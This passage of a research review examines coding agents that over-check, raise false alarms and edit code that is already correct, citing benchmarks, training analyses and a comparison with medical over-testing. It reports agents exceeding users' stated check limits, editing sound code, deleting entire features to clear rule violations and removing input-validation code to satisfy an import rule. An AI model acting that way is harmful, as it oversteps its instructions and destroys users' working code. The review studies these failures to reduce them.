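| GLM-5.3 | 3.4% | 82.6% | 51.1% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.4% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small model) | 6.8% | 70.3% | 53.6% | 16.7% |

The no-budget figures look alarming, but I-would-have-done-the-same cases probably account for most of them.

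In 26 of the 48 tasks (54%), removing the budget also removed the name of the test. The user asked only whether "the tests pass now", and running all the tests is a natural way to find out. Every model ran the full suite in a similar share of its runs, 50–55%, which suggests that the agents ran everything when the user hadn't said what to run, and seldom otherwise.

The last column is therefore a better measure of over-checking, at 14–43% of runs, though some of these cases are debatable. One task asked the agent to run a test "a few times" and report whether it was stable. After three passes, Claude Opus 5.5 usually chose to run it ten more times, which broke the rules. But a test that fails one time in ten will pass three times in a row 73% of the time, so ten more runs do provide information, though whether it is worth having depends on what the user wanted.

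Agents check more than the task needs in a sizeable minority of runs when the user doesn't say how much to check. When the user does, most of these models rarely exceed that amount. Claude Opus 5 exceeded stated limits far more often in ParanoiaEval, but it is an older model and worked in a different scaffold on harder tasks.

### Why a reward for success does not stop it

Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic test checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this method cannot teach an agent to stop checking, because over-checking begins at what they call silent forks, turns where some of the agent's possible next actions suit the task and others are excessive, but all lead to the same outcome. For example, if the user asked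 for one test run and the test has passed, the agent succeeds whether it reports the result or runs the test again.

In symbols, let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the reward it can then expect. Training changes the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

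At a silent fork, $Q(s,a)$ is the same for every action, so it can move outside the sum, leaving the gradient of the total probability of all the actions. That total is 1 for any parameters, so its gradient is zero, and so is the whole expression. If reporting and rerunning both succeed 98% of the time, this gradient makes neither more likely.

This explains why the habit survives training, but not where it comes from. A plausible source is the many turns that are not silent. When a patch might be wrong, another check can catch the fault and turn a failure into a success. A reward for success counts that gain and ignores the time the check took. Training would then favour checking wherever it fixes more than it breaks, and the habit could carry over to turns where it is useless. Luo and colleagues suggest something similar in ParanoiaEval, describing a tendency to generalise thorough checking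 beyond the point where it helps.

### Why a penalty on the whole run fails

The obvious remedy is to reward a run only if it succeeds without any excessive check. Luo and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt's reward with the average over several attempts at the same task. If all the attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

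Suppose a run passes $m$ silent forks, and the model acts in proportion at fork $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the other forks. A successful run then earns the reward with probability $\rho = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m$. A group of $G$ such runs contains both rewarded and unrewarded attempts with probability

$$1-(1-\rho)^G-\rho^G.$$

With groups of six and a 50% chance of restraint at each fork, 97% of groups are useful when the task has one fork, 55% when it has three, and 9% when it has six. A single slip loses the whole reward, so on long tasks nearly every attempt earns nothing.

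The experiment went much as the formula predicts. In 71% of the groups without a stated budget, every attempt got the same reward, and in 56%, no attempt earned the reward. After 12 rounds and 6,883 runs, the over-checking rate on the test tasks had risen from 59.4% to 64.6%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Training on single turns

The researchers' alternative, ForkDPO, applies the judgement at the turn where over-checking begins. It replays a successful run until the rules flag the first excessive action. The model then proposes up to 12 alternatives to that action, and the method keeps the first one that does only what the task requires, which is to submit if the required checks are complete and otherwise to run the missing check once. In 264 of 317 cases, one of the model's proposals qualified, so the model was able to stop but often did not.

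Each pair of actions then serves as a training example for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred action more likely relative to the rejected one. For a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$, the method minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,h(a^-)-h(a^+)}\right),\qquad h(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original model and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the gap between the two actions widens. Unlike the reward for success, it does not need the two actions to have different outcomes.

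In an earlier trial that trained only against excess, the model learned to do less of everything, and up to 12% of its runs on one set of tasks ended without the check the user had asked for. Luo and colleagues therefore added a second kind of pair that trains the model to run a required check rather than submit without it. In the trial, adding these pairs eliminated the skipped checks.

When no budget was stated, ForkDPO reduced over-checking from 70.3% to 58.9% of runs and cut the median run time from 143 seconds to 90. Ordinary DPO, trained on pairs from randomly chosen turns, only reduced over-checking to 67.7%, which supports the claim that it matters which turns the training pairs come from. Nearly all of ForkDPO's improvement came from fewer repeated tests and other small checks, which fell from 16.7% to 6.3% of runs. Over-checking with the full test suite barely changed, from 53.6%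 to 52.6%, but running the full suite was often a fair reading of the request, so it isn't clear that this rate should have fallen.

As a side effect, the number of runs with edits outside the requested scope rose from 7 to 14 of the 384 runs on tasks with a stated budget. The numbers are small, and no training pair covered such edits. But an unrequested edit can do more damage than an unrequested test, so a method that replaces such tests with such edits would be harmful overall.

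### What the extra checking costs

The main evidence against a link between over-checking and harm comes from the same study. During the GRPO training, the small model's over-checking runs succeeded 97.8% of the time and its other runs 96.5%. For the four larger models on the test tasks, over-checking runs succeeded 98.8–100% of the time and other runs 100%. But when Luo and colleagues compared successful runs of the same task by the same agent, the over-checking runs typically took about one and a half times as long. Completion rates were also close in ParanoiaEval, at 92.7% for runs with an unneeded precaution and 94% for all runs with the deciding fact.

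Success was easy to achieve in the silent-forks experiment, however. In 35 of the 48 test tasks, the agent only had to run tests and report the result, and the automatic grader passed it if the project's files stayed unchanged, even if the report was wrong. Extra test runs rarely change files, so they were unlikely to lower the success rate, and they could not raise it by making the report more accurate. The comparison is good evidence that over-checking seldom leads to unwanted edits on simple tasks, but it provides little evidence about tasks where the agent has written a complicated patch and might alter it after a false alarm.

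Without a stated budget, Qwen3.5-4B failed about 11 of its 192 test runs. An appendix describes the failures that involved over-checking, all of them on tasks from one project, Feast. The agent had to run some tests, which the researchers had already confirmed passed, and report the result. Instead, it ran the full suite between 2 and 17 times. In most of these failures, it then added a configuration file for the test program to the project, which it was supposed to leave unchanged. Others ran out of time or steps.

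These runs come close to a complete verification cascade. The code the user asked about was sound, the agent checked far more than it needed to, and the checking led to an unrequested change that made the task fail. The appendix does not describe the alarm that prompted the change. Probably the full suite reported errors unrelated to the request, as it did for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the agent tried to get rid of them. The damage was one stray file, which a developer who noticed it could delete in seconds, but which could otherwise change how the project's tests run from then on. These few failures, all by a small model on a single project, show that such cascades happen but not that they are common.

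### Why doctors over-test

Doctors order needless tests for partly similar reasons. *Why clinicians overtest* (Lam, Pickles and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 65 articles on the subject. Fear of lawsuits came up most often, in 34 articles, followed by pressure from patients (29), gaps in knowledge (25) and discomfort with uncertainty (24). In one survey of American emergency doctors, 97% had ordered advanced scans they thought unnecessary, because they feared a lawsuit or missing an unlikely diagnosis. In another, doctors' most common reasons for ordering low-value tests included reducing uncertainty (84%) and "just to be safe" (78%).

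The number of articles about a motive shows how much attention it has received, not how strongly it affects doctors. Several studies in the review found that fear of lawsuits was not a major factor. Doctors also give this fear less weight when they describe a particular case. Ganguli and colleagues asked the internists in their 2019 survey why they had followed up the finding that began their latest cascade. The most common reason was that the finding seemed clinically important (59.1%), followed by the norms of their practice or community (43.7%). Fear of being sued came third (30.8%), and 20.1% cited the patient's request.

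*Why Do Physicians Pursue Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings?* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes factors in the doctor, such as discomfort with uncertainty, from factors in the health system, such as malpractice law. The same distinction is useful for agents, whose checking depends partly on the model's training and partly on the scaffold and the user's instructions.

The closest parallel between over-checking by agents and over-testing by doctors is in the incentives. Lam and colleagues note that society increasingly punishes doctors more for failing to act than for acting needlessly. An agent rewarded for success has a similar incentive, because it loses the whole reward if it misses an error but loses nothing if it runs a needless check. Doctors also order more tests when ordering is easy, and an agent can start a full test suite with one short command.

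The parallel with fear and discomfort is much weaker. After noting that a test had passed three times, Qwen3.5-4B wrote "let me run one more time to confirm" and ran it again. A nervous doctor might use the same words, but the training account explains the agent's behaviour without any feeling. The stakes also differ, because a doctor who skips a test may miss a real disease, even if the chance is small, whereas an agent loses nothing by stopping at a silent fork.

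That may be why agents respond so readily to a stated limit. A stated budget reduced rule-breaking by the four larger models from 64–98% of runs to 3–21%. One study in the review found that prostate screening rates fell only from 91.7% to 80.4% when official bodies in Canada and the United States began to advise against routine screening, though the two changes are not strictly comparable. A doctor who follows a new guideline may still have to refuse a worried patient and answer for a missed cancer years later.

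## How often agents mistake sound work for faulty work

A cascade can't happen without a false alarm, where an agent mistakes sound work for faulty work. Benchmark scores don't measure how often agents do this, because they only record whether the work was right at the end of the run, and the agent may have changed the work several times after the check.

### Ten agents at the command line

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* avoids this problem by replaying the runs. Ten agents, with models ranging from the small Qwen3.5-9B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, attempted each of the 89 command-line tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times. Three language-model judges read the record of each run and marked the first point at which the agent had a complete solution, right or wrong. They also noted whether the agent then checked the solution and whether the first round of checks showed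 a fault. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the benchmark's own tests on the result. This worked for 98% of the runs they tried to replay.

In one run, the agent had to complete a proof that adding two numbers in either order gives the same result. It wrote the proof in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and ran the Coq compiler, which rejected one line. The agent rewrote that part and the proof compiled. The replay confirmed that the first proof was wrong, so this was a true alarm followed by a successful repair.

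The agents checked 99.5% of their first solutions, although the scaffold's basic instructions did not tell them to. On average across the ten agents:

- 90% of correct solutions passed the check.
- The check detected 61% of wrong solutions.
- 93% of alarms pointed to a real fault.
- Agents repaired 49% of the errors they detected, with a range from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2.

The share of correct solutions rose from 32% at the first complete solution to 57% at the end of the run. The agent that gained least improved by almost 15 points.

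These results are the strongest evidence that missed errors are a larger problem than false alarms. At the average rates, about 680 of every 1,000 first solutions would be wrong, and the checks would miss 262 of them. The other 320 would be right, and the checks would wrongly flag 31. That is more than eight missed errors for every false alarm. Passing the checks was also weak evidence that a solution was right, since only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

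Part of the 25-point gain may come from ordinary drafting. The judges had to count the first complete attempt even if the agent later called it preliminary, so some "wrong first solutions" were probably drafts the agent meant to improve anyway.

The false-alarm rate of about 10% is also less certain than it looks. It is based on roughly 800 correct first solutions, and the judges made mistakes. On 20 runs that people had labelled, each judge matched the human labels only 77–87% of the time. A majority vote among the three judges should have removed many of these mistakes, but even a few wrong labels matter when the rate is this low. The judges also recorded an alarm whenever a command's output contradicted the task, even if the agent did not notice at first, which may have raised the rate. However, they labelled only the first round of checks, so the rate leaves out false alarms from later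 rounds.

A second study, *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), found a similar detection rate but more false alarms. A verifier that checked agents' finished work on retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong results (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%).

### When most first solutions are right

The terminal agents' alarms were mostly true because their first solutions were mostly wrong. If a share $p$ of first solutions is right, and the check has sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$, the share of alarms that are true is

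$$\frac{(1-p)\,s}{(1-p)\,s+p\,(1-c)}.$$

The table applies the terminal study's average rates ($s$ = 61%, $c$ = 90%) to 1,000 first solutions and varies only how many of them are right.

| First solutions that are right | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% (the study's average) | 418 | 262 | 31 | 93% |
| 50% | 307 | 193 | 49 | 86% |
| 80% | 123 | 77 | 78 | 61% |
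| 90% | 61 | 39 | 88 | 41% |

When 90% of first solutions are right, only 41% of the same check's alarms are true. False alarms start to outnumber missed errors once about 80% of first solutions are right. An alarm this unreliable may still be worth investigating, but it is a poor reason to rewrite the work straight away.

The study's individual agents fit this pattern. Qwen3.5-9B got only 12% of its first solutions right, and 99% of its alarms were true. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 49% right, and 87% and 85% of their alarms were true, close to the 86% in the table. But none of the ten agents got more than half of its first solutions right, so the last two rows are extrapolations. Those rows are still realistic for coding. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the same models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, ended up solving 81% and 83% of tasks, though their first solutions may have been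 right less often.

The calculation assumes that the check's sensitivity and specificity stay the same as agents improve, but sensitivity did not stay the same in the study. Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% of its errors, Opus 4.8 detected 58% and GPT-5.5 detected 50%. A likely reason is that better agents avoid the obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to spot. With Opus 4.8's own rates, 39% of alarms would be true at 90% accuracy, instead of 41%. Errors may also become harder to repair. Of three older models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), the most accurate corrected 17% of its own errors, while the other two corrected 27% and 29%.

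In the terminal study, the false-alarm rate stayed between about 7% and 13% for every agent, with no clear trend. It could still fall if future agents write more accurate checks. For an agent with 90% accuracy, halving the rate would raise the share of true alarms from 41% to 58%, so many of its alarms would still be false.

### Why repeated checks don't add up

Agents often check the same work more than once. If the checks are independent, the formula for the patient who takes 20 blood tests, $1-c^n$, also gives the chance that sound work gets at least one false alarm. With five checks and a specificity of 90%, as in the terminal study, that chance is $1-0.9^5$, or 41%.

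Checks by one model are seldom independent, though. An agent that has misunderstood the task will usually repeat the mistake in every test it writes. In the earlier shop software example, the agent thought that an empty list of orders should produce a blank page. Five tests based on that belief would all fail, but probably none would if the agent had understood the task correctly. Tests after the first therefore add little to the risk of a false alarm, so the formula overstates that risk.

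Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, measured how often AI models repeat the same verdict when judging whether short pieces of hardware code meet a written specification. Three commercial models each gave five verdicts on each piece, with settings that let the answers vary, and all five agreed in 93–94% of cases. If a model with that level of agreement has a 10% false-alarm rate and its verdicts on sound code split in 7% of cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in five verdicts is at most 10% + ⅘ × 7%, or about 16%, far below the 41% for independent checks. The factor is ⅘ because at least one of the five verdicts in each split case is a false alarm already counted in the 10%.

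Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the logical relation between pairs of sentences and found that their errors overlapped heavily. By its formula, the nine verdicts carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models would never raise that above about 2.6. Checks of different kinds probably overlap less. A compiler, for instance, doesn't interpret the user's request, so it can't repeat an agent's misreading of it.

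The same overlap makes repetition a weak remedy for missed errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations by one model instead of using a single evaluation raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a reason. A verifier built from the same family of models as the agent tends to miss the kinds of error the agent tends to make, and running it again doesn't change that. ("Cascade" in this title just means a series of checks.)

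### Self-correction without tools

The terminal agents could run their work and see what happened. Models that can only reread their own reasoning seem to raise many more false alarms. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that models without outside feedback struggle to verify their own reasoning and often make their answers worse when they try to correct them.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) examined this over several rounds of correction, using eight open models and six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its reasoning in separate steps and then judges whether its answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it looks for the first faulty step, deletes that step and everything after it, and continues from there. The loop ends when the model accepts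 an answer, can't find a faulty step, or reaches the round limit.

When the models gave one verdict per round, they flagged 68% of wrong answers but also 33% of right ones. Self-correction turned 10.9% of the initially right answers wrong and fixed 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

Whether that is a net loss depends on how many answers were right to begin with, because the two percentages refer to different groups. If a share $A$ was right, the losses equal the gains when

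$$0.109\,A=0.062\,(1-A),\qquad\text{so}\qquad A=\frac{0.062}{0.109+0.062}\approx 36\%.$$

Above that accuracy, self-correction breaks more answers than it fixes. The models averaged about 52% accuracy before correction, which implies a net loss of nearly three correct answers in every 100.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates the chance of an alarm from the chance that the revision then breaks or fixes the answer, as does the earlier formula for the net harm of one more check. A model can lose accuracy by raising too many false alarms, revising badly, or both.

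The accuracies that Samanta and colleagues report suggest a smaller loss than three in 100. Across the 48 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average after self-correction, assuming that the two sets of figures come from the same runs. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 61% to 30% and GPT-OSS-120B fell from 65% to 46%. Without these two cases, average accuracy rose slightly. The 36% is a rough figure because the broken and fixed rates don't match these accuracies. One possible reason is that the rates are averages over rounds of correction, which may give extra weight to questions that stayed in the loop for a long time.

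Over successive rounds, the models became more likely to flag wrong answers, but their specificity fell sharply as they rejected a growing share of right answers too. Selection may explain part of this. Right answers that a model recognises leave the loop in the first round, so later rounds contain more of the ones it finds hard to recognise. Samanta and colleagues also note that the questions that reach later rounds are harder. The drop in specificity therefore doesn't prove that repeated correction makes a model a worse judge, but whatever the cause, a right answer that stays in the loop is increasingly likely to be rejected.

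### Voting rules and a way back

Samanta and colleagues then tried collecting nine verdicts per round and sending the answer back for correction if any, most or all of the verdicts were negative. The last column of the table gives the break-even accuracy for each rule, calculated the same way as the 36%.

| Rule for sending an answer back | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers left alone | Right answers broken | Wrong answers fixed | Break-even accuracy |
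|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 68.3% | 66.9% | 10.9% | 6.2% | 36% |
| Any of nine says wrong | 94.6% | 30.9% | 21.4% | 8.1% | 27% |
| Majority says wrong | 70.2% | 69.9% | 12.7% | 6.3% | 33% |
| All nine say wrong | 34.7% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 37% |

Under the "any" rule, the models caught almost every wrong answer but sent back more than two-thirds of the right ones. They would have sent back even more right answers if the verdicts had been independent. A single verdict had a specificity of 66.9%, so nine independent verdicts would all accept a right answer only 3% of the time. In practice, all nine accepted a right answer 31% of the time.

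Requiring all nine verdicts to agree cut both the damage and the repairs by almost half, with damage falling to 6.0% of right answers, so the break-even accuracy barely moved. An agent that is usually right would still lose less under this rule because it would change fewer answers. Majority voting made hardly any difference, as expected if the nine verdicts mostly repeat one another. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes the same trade-off on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. When more verdicts had to agree before the system rejected a solution, more valid solutions survived, but so did more invalid ones.

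A better remedy came from looking at how the correction loop ended. When the model finished by accepting an answer, self-correction had made 2.5% of the initially correct answers wrong and fixed 6.4% of the wrong ones. When the model judged an answer wrong but couldn't find a faulty step, 51.3% of the initially correct answers became wrong and 2.0% of the wrong ones were fixed. When it ran out of rounds, the figures were 77.4% and 5.4%.

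Samanta and colleagues added a safeguard that restores the first answer in the last two cases. With it, GPT-OSS-20B scored 63% on AIME instead of 30%, slightly above the 61% it started with. Across all 48 combinations, average accuracy ended about one point above the starting level instead of slightly below it. The safeguard helps, without making the verdicts more accurate, because a model that never accepts a corrected answer was often wrong to reject its first one. It can't help when the model replaces a right answer with a wrong one and accepts it, which may be why Qwen2.5-32B still fell from 53% to 47% on AIME.

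These models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the largest models have, and they used no tools. A coding agent can run a program before judging it faulty. The terminal agents wrongly flagged about 10% of their correct solutions, compared with 33% for a single verdict from these models. The tasks and models also differ, so tools may not explain the whole gap. The results are most relevant to agents that judge their work by rereading it, for example when a task has no tests or the program takes too long to run.

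### False alarms from AI code reviewers

AI code reviewers often judge code without running it, and their false-alarm rates vary widely. In the main part of Mahmud's study, 12 reviewers (11 models, one of them in two versions) examined 114 pairs of hardware modules. Each pair had one correct and one faulty module, confirmed by simulation, and the reviewers saw one module at a time. Individual reviewers rejected between 1.8% and 58.8% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. In total, they made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, the reverse of the pattern among the terminal agents.

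Two of the reviewers show how much the false-alarm rate matters when most code is sound. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.4 each missed 3.5% of the faulty modules, but Haiku rejected 1.8% of the correct ones and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. If only 5% of modules were faulty, about 74% of the modules Haiku rejected would be faulty, compared with about 15% of those GPT-5.4 rejected.

Mahmud read the false rejections and found three recurring causes: the reviewers misapplied the rules of the hardware language, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal code because they considered it the wrong dialect. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found similar mistakes in reviews of short Python programs, mostly by older models. In 48% of 4,190 false rejections, the reviewer claimed a flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would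 make it fail. In another 14%, the reviewer cited a requirement that the task did not contain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected between 26% and 62% of the correct programs, depending on the test set and the instructions.

Asking for more explanation had opposite effects in the two studies. On one of Jin and Chen's test sets, GPT-4o rejected 26% of correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73% when it also had to explain and fix any fault it found. In Mahmud's study, asking for the reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mainly by reducing false alarms. The order probably explains part of the difference. Jin and Chen's instructions put the verdict first, so the model could only use the explanation to defend it. Mahmud tested the order separately and found that telling models to trace the code step by step did not help if they had to give the verdict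 first. Asking for a fix may also bias the model towards finding a fault.

Neither study shows how often a reviewer raises false alarms on real changes to large projects. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) comes closer, but with only five sound changes to open-source projects. GitHub Copilot reviewed the changes, and two agents received its comments. Each agent edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. This is not a false-alarm rate, because Copilot's comments were mostly about code quality, and it can be fair to suggest tidying up sound code. The comments also may not have caused the edits. When the same agents reviewed the changes without Copilot, one edited the code in 16 of 25 runs and the other in all 25. Wynter's company sells a competing checker, which caused no edits on these changes.

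Reviewers of large changes also miss far more than those in Mahmud's study. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 174 real code changes in *CR-Bench-v2*, each with a known defect. The best reviewers found about a third of the defects, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8%. Finding a particular defect in a large project is much harder than recognizing that a short module is faulty when given its full specification. The study included no changes known to be sound, so it can't show whether the reviewers that missed so many defects also raised few false alarms.

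### Tests that reject every valid solution

Coding agents often write their own tests, and errors in these tests can be hard to notice. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write a program that would decide whether any proposed solution to a task was valid. They then ran each program on hidden valid and invalid solutions. Depending on the model, the programs accepted only 21–70% of the valid solutions but rejected 79–96% of the invalid ones. Some valid solutions failed because the program crashed or ran out of time, but for every model, most failures were outright rejections.

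In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88–96% of these false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one task, which involved a request to a bank about a credit card, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program with a list of permitted operations. It left out a harmless lookup that the task allowed, so the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent had tried to test the program on a solution of its own that didn't use the lookup, but the test failed because the agent had used up its allowance for running commands. It submitted the program without ever seeing it accept a valid solution.

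These rates are much worse than the terminal agents' 10%, probably because the programs had to accept every valid way of doing a task, including ways their author had not thought of. A terminal agent's check only had to suit the solution the agent had just written. An agent's tests may therefore look reliable on its own work but still raise many false alarms when another agent solves the same task differently.

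## Corrections to work that was already right

A false alarm does damage only when the agent changes something because of it. In three experiments from 2026, agents received code that was already right and often changed it anyway. The agent was led to suspect a fault by a user's bug report in one experiment, its own review in another, and an outdated document in the third.

### A report of a bug that is gone

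In FixedBench, an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, the suspicion of a bug came from the user. Agents were given reports of bugs that were already fixed, and they made needless edits in 35–65% of cases. Projects do receive such reports. The researchers cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of all bug reports, though many duplicates concern bugs that are still open.

They then gave two of the models four different instructions. The table shows how often each model made a needless edit.

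| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is gone, report that and change nothing | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug first did not reduce needless edits compared with giving it the bug report alone. Sonnet's rate barely changed, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose. But this instruction also told the agent to fix the bug afterwards, and the rate of needless edits was 9 to 11 percentage points lower than with the plain order to edit. The check probably helped somewhat, and the order to fix something cancelled the benefit.

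The last instruction worked much better because it made doing nothing an acceptable result. It hardly changed how often Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone, which was 81% of runs with this instruction and 79.5% when it was told to reproduce the bug and then fix it. With the reproduce-then-fix instruction, Sonnet left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs, so in at least 14% of runs it edited the code after recognising that the bug was gone. Those runs make up at least two-fifths of its needless edits under that instruction. The equivalent in the haemoglobin case would have been to go ahead with the endoscopy after the clean second sample had come back normal.

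When Sonnet was given only the bug report, it apparently made most needless edits simply because it hadn't recognised that the bug was already fixed. Only 26% of the runs with an edit included any sign that it had recognised the fix, compared with 91% of the runs without an edit. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the run records. On 50 runs that the researchers also labelled, about 80% of the labels it assigned were right, and it found 75% of those that people had assigned.

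Checking mostly protected code that was already correct in this experiment. Sonnet looked at the project's history in 64% of the runs where it left the code alone, against 31% of the runs where it made an edit. It tried to reproduce the bug before any edit in 49% of the former and 30% of the latter. These are only correlations, but the researchers also varied what the agents could find out. When they removed the history and left the agents to install the software themselves, needless edits rose to 50% for Sonnet and 47.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. When they added a correct test for the bug, the rates fell to about 27% and 30%. More reasoning made no significant difference. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest.

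FixedBench therefore supports the part of the third premise about agents that act without any alarm, but gives little support to the idea that agents' own checks mislead them. It also does not show that the edits did damage, because the researchers did not test whether they broke anything. In 87% of the runs with an edit, Sonnet fixed a problem similar to the reported one, and some of these problems may have been real. In 47% of them, it made a change that did not affect the program's behavior (a run could include both).

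### Permission to do nothing

Agents that are permitted to leave code alone may do so even when it is still wrong. In 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied faulty patches written by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, and gave the agents the original bug reports, so the right response was to edit the code. The table compares how often agents edited the correct code and the faulty code.

| Model and instruction | Correct code edited | Faulty code edited |
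|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report alone | 35.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, may leave the code alone | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report alone | 39.5% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, may leave the code alone | 11.5% | 6.4% |

Both models edited correct code at least as often as faulty code, whichever instruction they had, so their decisions to edit were no better than chance at identifying faulty code. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, since the faulty patches came from tasks that GPT-5 nano had failed, which are probably harder. Even so, a model that can recognize faulty code should edit it more often than correct code. The permission made both models edit less without making them better at telling when an edit was needed.

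The faulty patch also seems to have misled the agents. Sonnet solved 27.3% of these tasks when it started from the original code, but only 8.7% when the faulty patch was in place, and 6.0% when it was also allowed to leave the code unchanged. An agent can mistake a partial fix for a complete one, especially if it takes a recent commit as evidence that somebody has dealt with the problem.

### A review of a correct change

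In Wynter's study, the agent had no bug report and had to find any faults itself. Three Claude models each reviewed the five sound changes five times. Each change added a small feature to an open-source project. The agent had to check the change against the project's conventions and structure, fix any problems the change introduced, and keep the edits small. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the two agents from the Copilot comparison, edited the code in 64% and 100% of these runs. Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, also altered the code in every run, editing it in 80% of them and deleting the new feature in the other five.

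Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to a verification cascade, because the agent reviewed sound work and the review led to an edit. The five deletions clearly harmed the user, who lost a working feature.

The evidence is thinner for the other edits, which averaged 8 to 22 lines depending on the model. Wynter did not test whether they broke anything, and the results do not show what the agent thought was wrong. Some were probably tidying rather than attempts to fix a supposed fault. The sample is also small. Each model reviewed each change five times, so all five of Fable's deletions could have come from a single change. And the agents had no tools to compile the code or run its tests, which would have been the easiest way to dismiss a false alarm.

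A second set of agents used findings from CodeAssure, the checker sold by Wynter's company. It compares code with a list of the project's rules and reports where the code breaks one. It reported nothing that needed action on the sound changes, and the agents did not edit the code in any of 75 runs.

The two groups had different instructions. One had to review the change and fix any problems, while the other had to fix the checker's findings, of which there were none. Wynter acknowledges that the study therefore cannot separate the effect of the checker from that of the instructions. Nine free code-analysis tools also reported nothing on the lines these changes touched, so an agent told to fix only their findings would presumably have stopped too. The 75 runs do show that agents stop when their task is limited to a list and the list is empty.

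Such an agent also depends on the list being complete. In another of Wynter's changes, a function gained a new required input, which broke four existing calls to it. The checker reported only one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed that call and left the other three broken. When it reviewed the change without the checker, it fixed all four every time. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the new input a default value, which fixed every call.

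### Deleting the feature to remove the fault

Fable's deletions on sound changes were part of a wider pattern. Wynter also planted 31 defects in 25 other changes, most of them violations of project rules. For example, a new file in the data-storage code might import code from the part of the program that serves web pages, which the project forbids. The proper repair is to move or rewrite the offending code. Deleting the new file also removes the violation, but it removes the feature the user wanted too. The table shows how often agents removed the feature along with all the defects, out of 125 runs for each entry.

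| Model | No checker | Checker, deletion check off | Checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The deletion check is a simple addition. If a file that the change added disappears, the checker reports the loss as a new finding, and the agent gets one more session to deal with it. Just telling agents where the defects were did not reliably prevent deletions. It cut them by more than half for Fable and made almost no difference for Sonnet, while Haiku deleted more.

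Most of the prevented deletions became proper repairs. When only repairs that compiled and kept the feature are counted as successes, the deletion check raised the success rate from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable, although Fable's gain could be due to chance. Without the checker, the rates were 26%, 46% and 45%, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate how well the checker works, because its rule list covered the kinds of defect that Wynter had planted.

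The deletion check looks only for missing files, so it did not detect when an agent emptied a file or removed a function from one. In two Python changes, agents satisfied a rule about imports by deleting the code that validated users' input, but left the file in place. In another project, Fable kept the files but rewrote them in ways that did not compile. The check also raised the cost per change by 13–42%.

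The defects were real, so these deletions are not verification cascades. But an agent that removes a whole feature to get rid of a minor fault can do the same when the fault is imaginary, as Fable's five runs on correct changes show. Similarly, false alarms in the PLCO screening trial did the most harm when doctors responded by removing an ovary.

### An outdated standard

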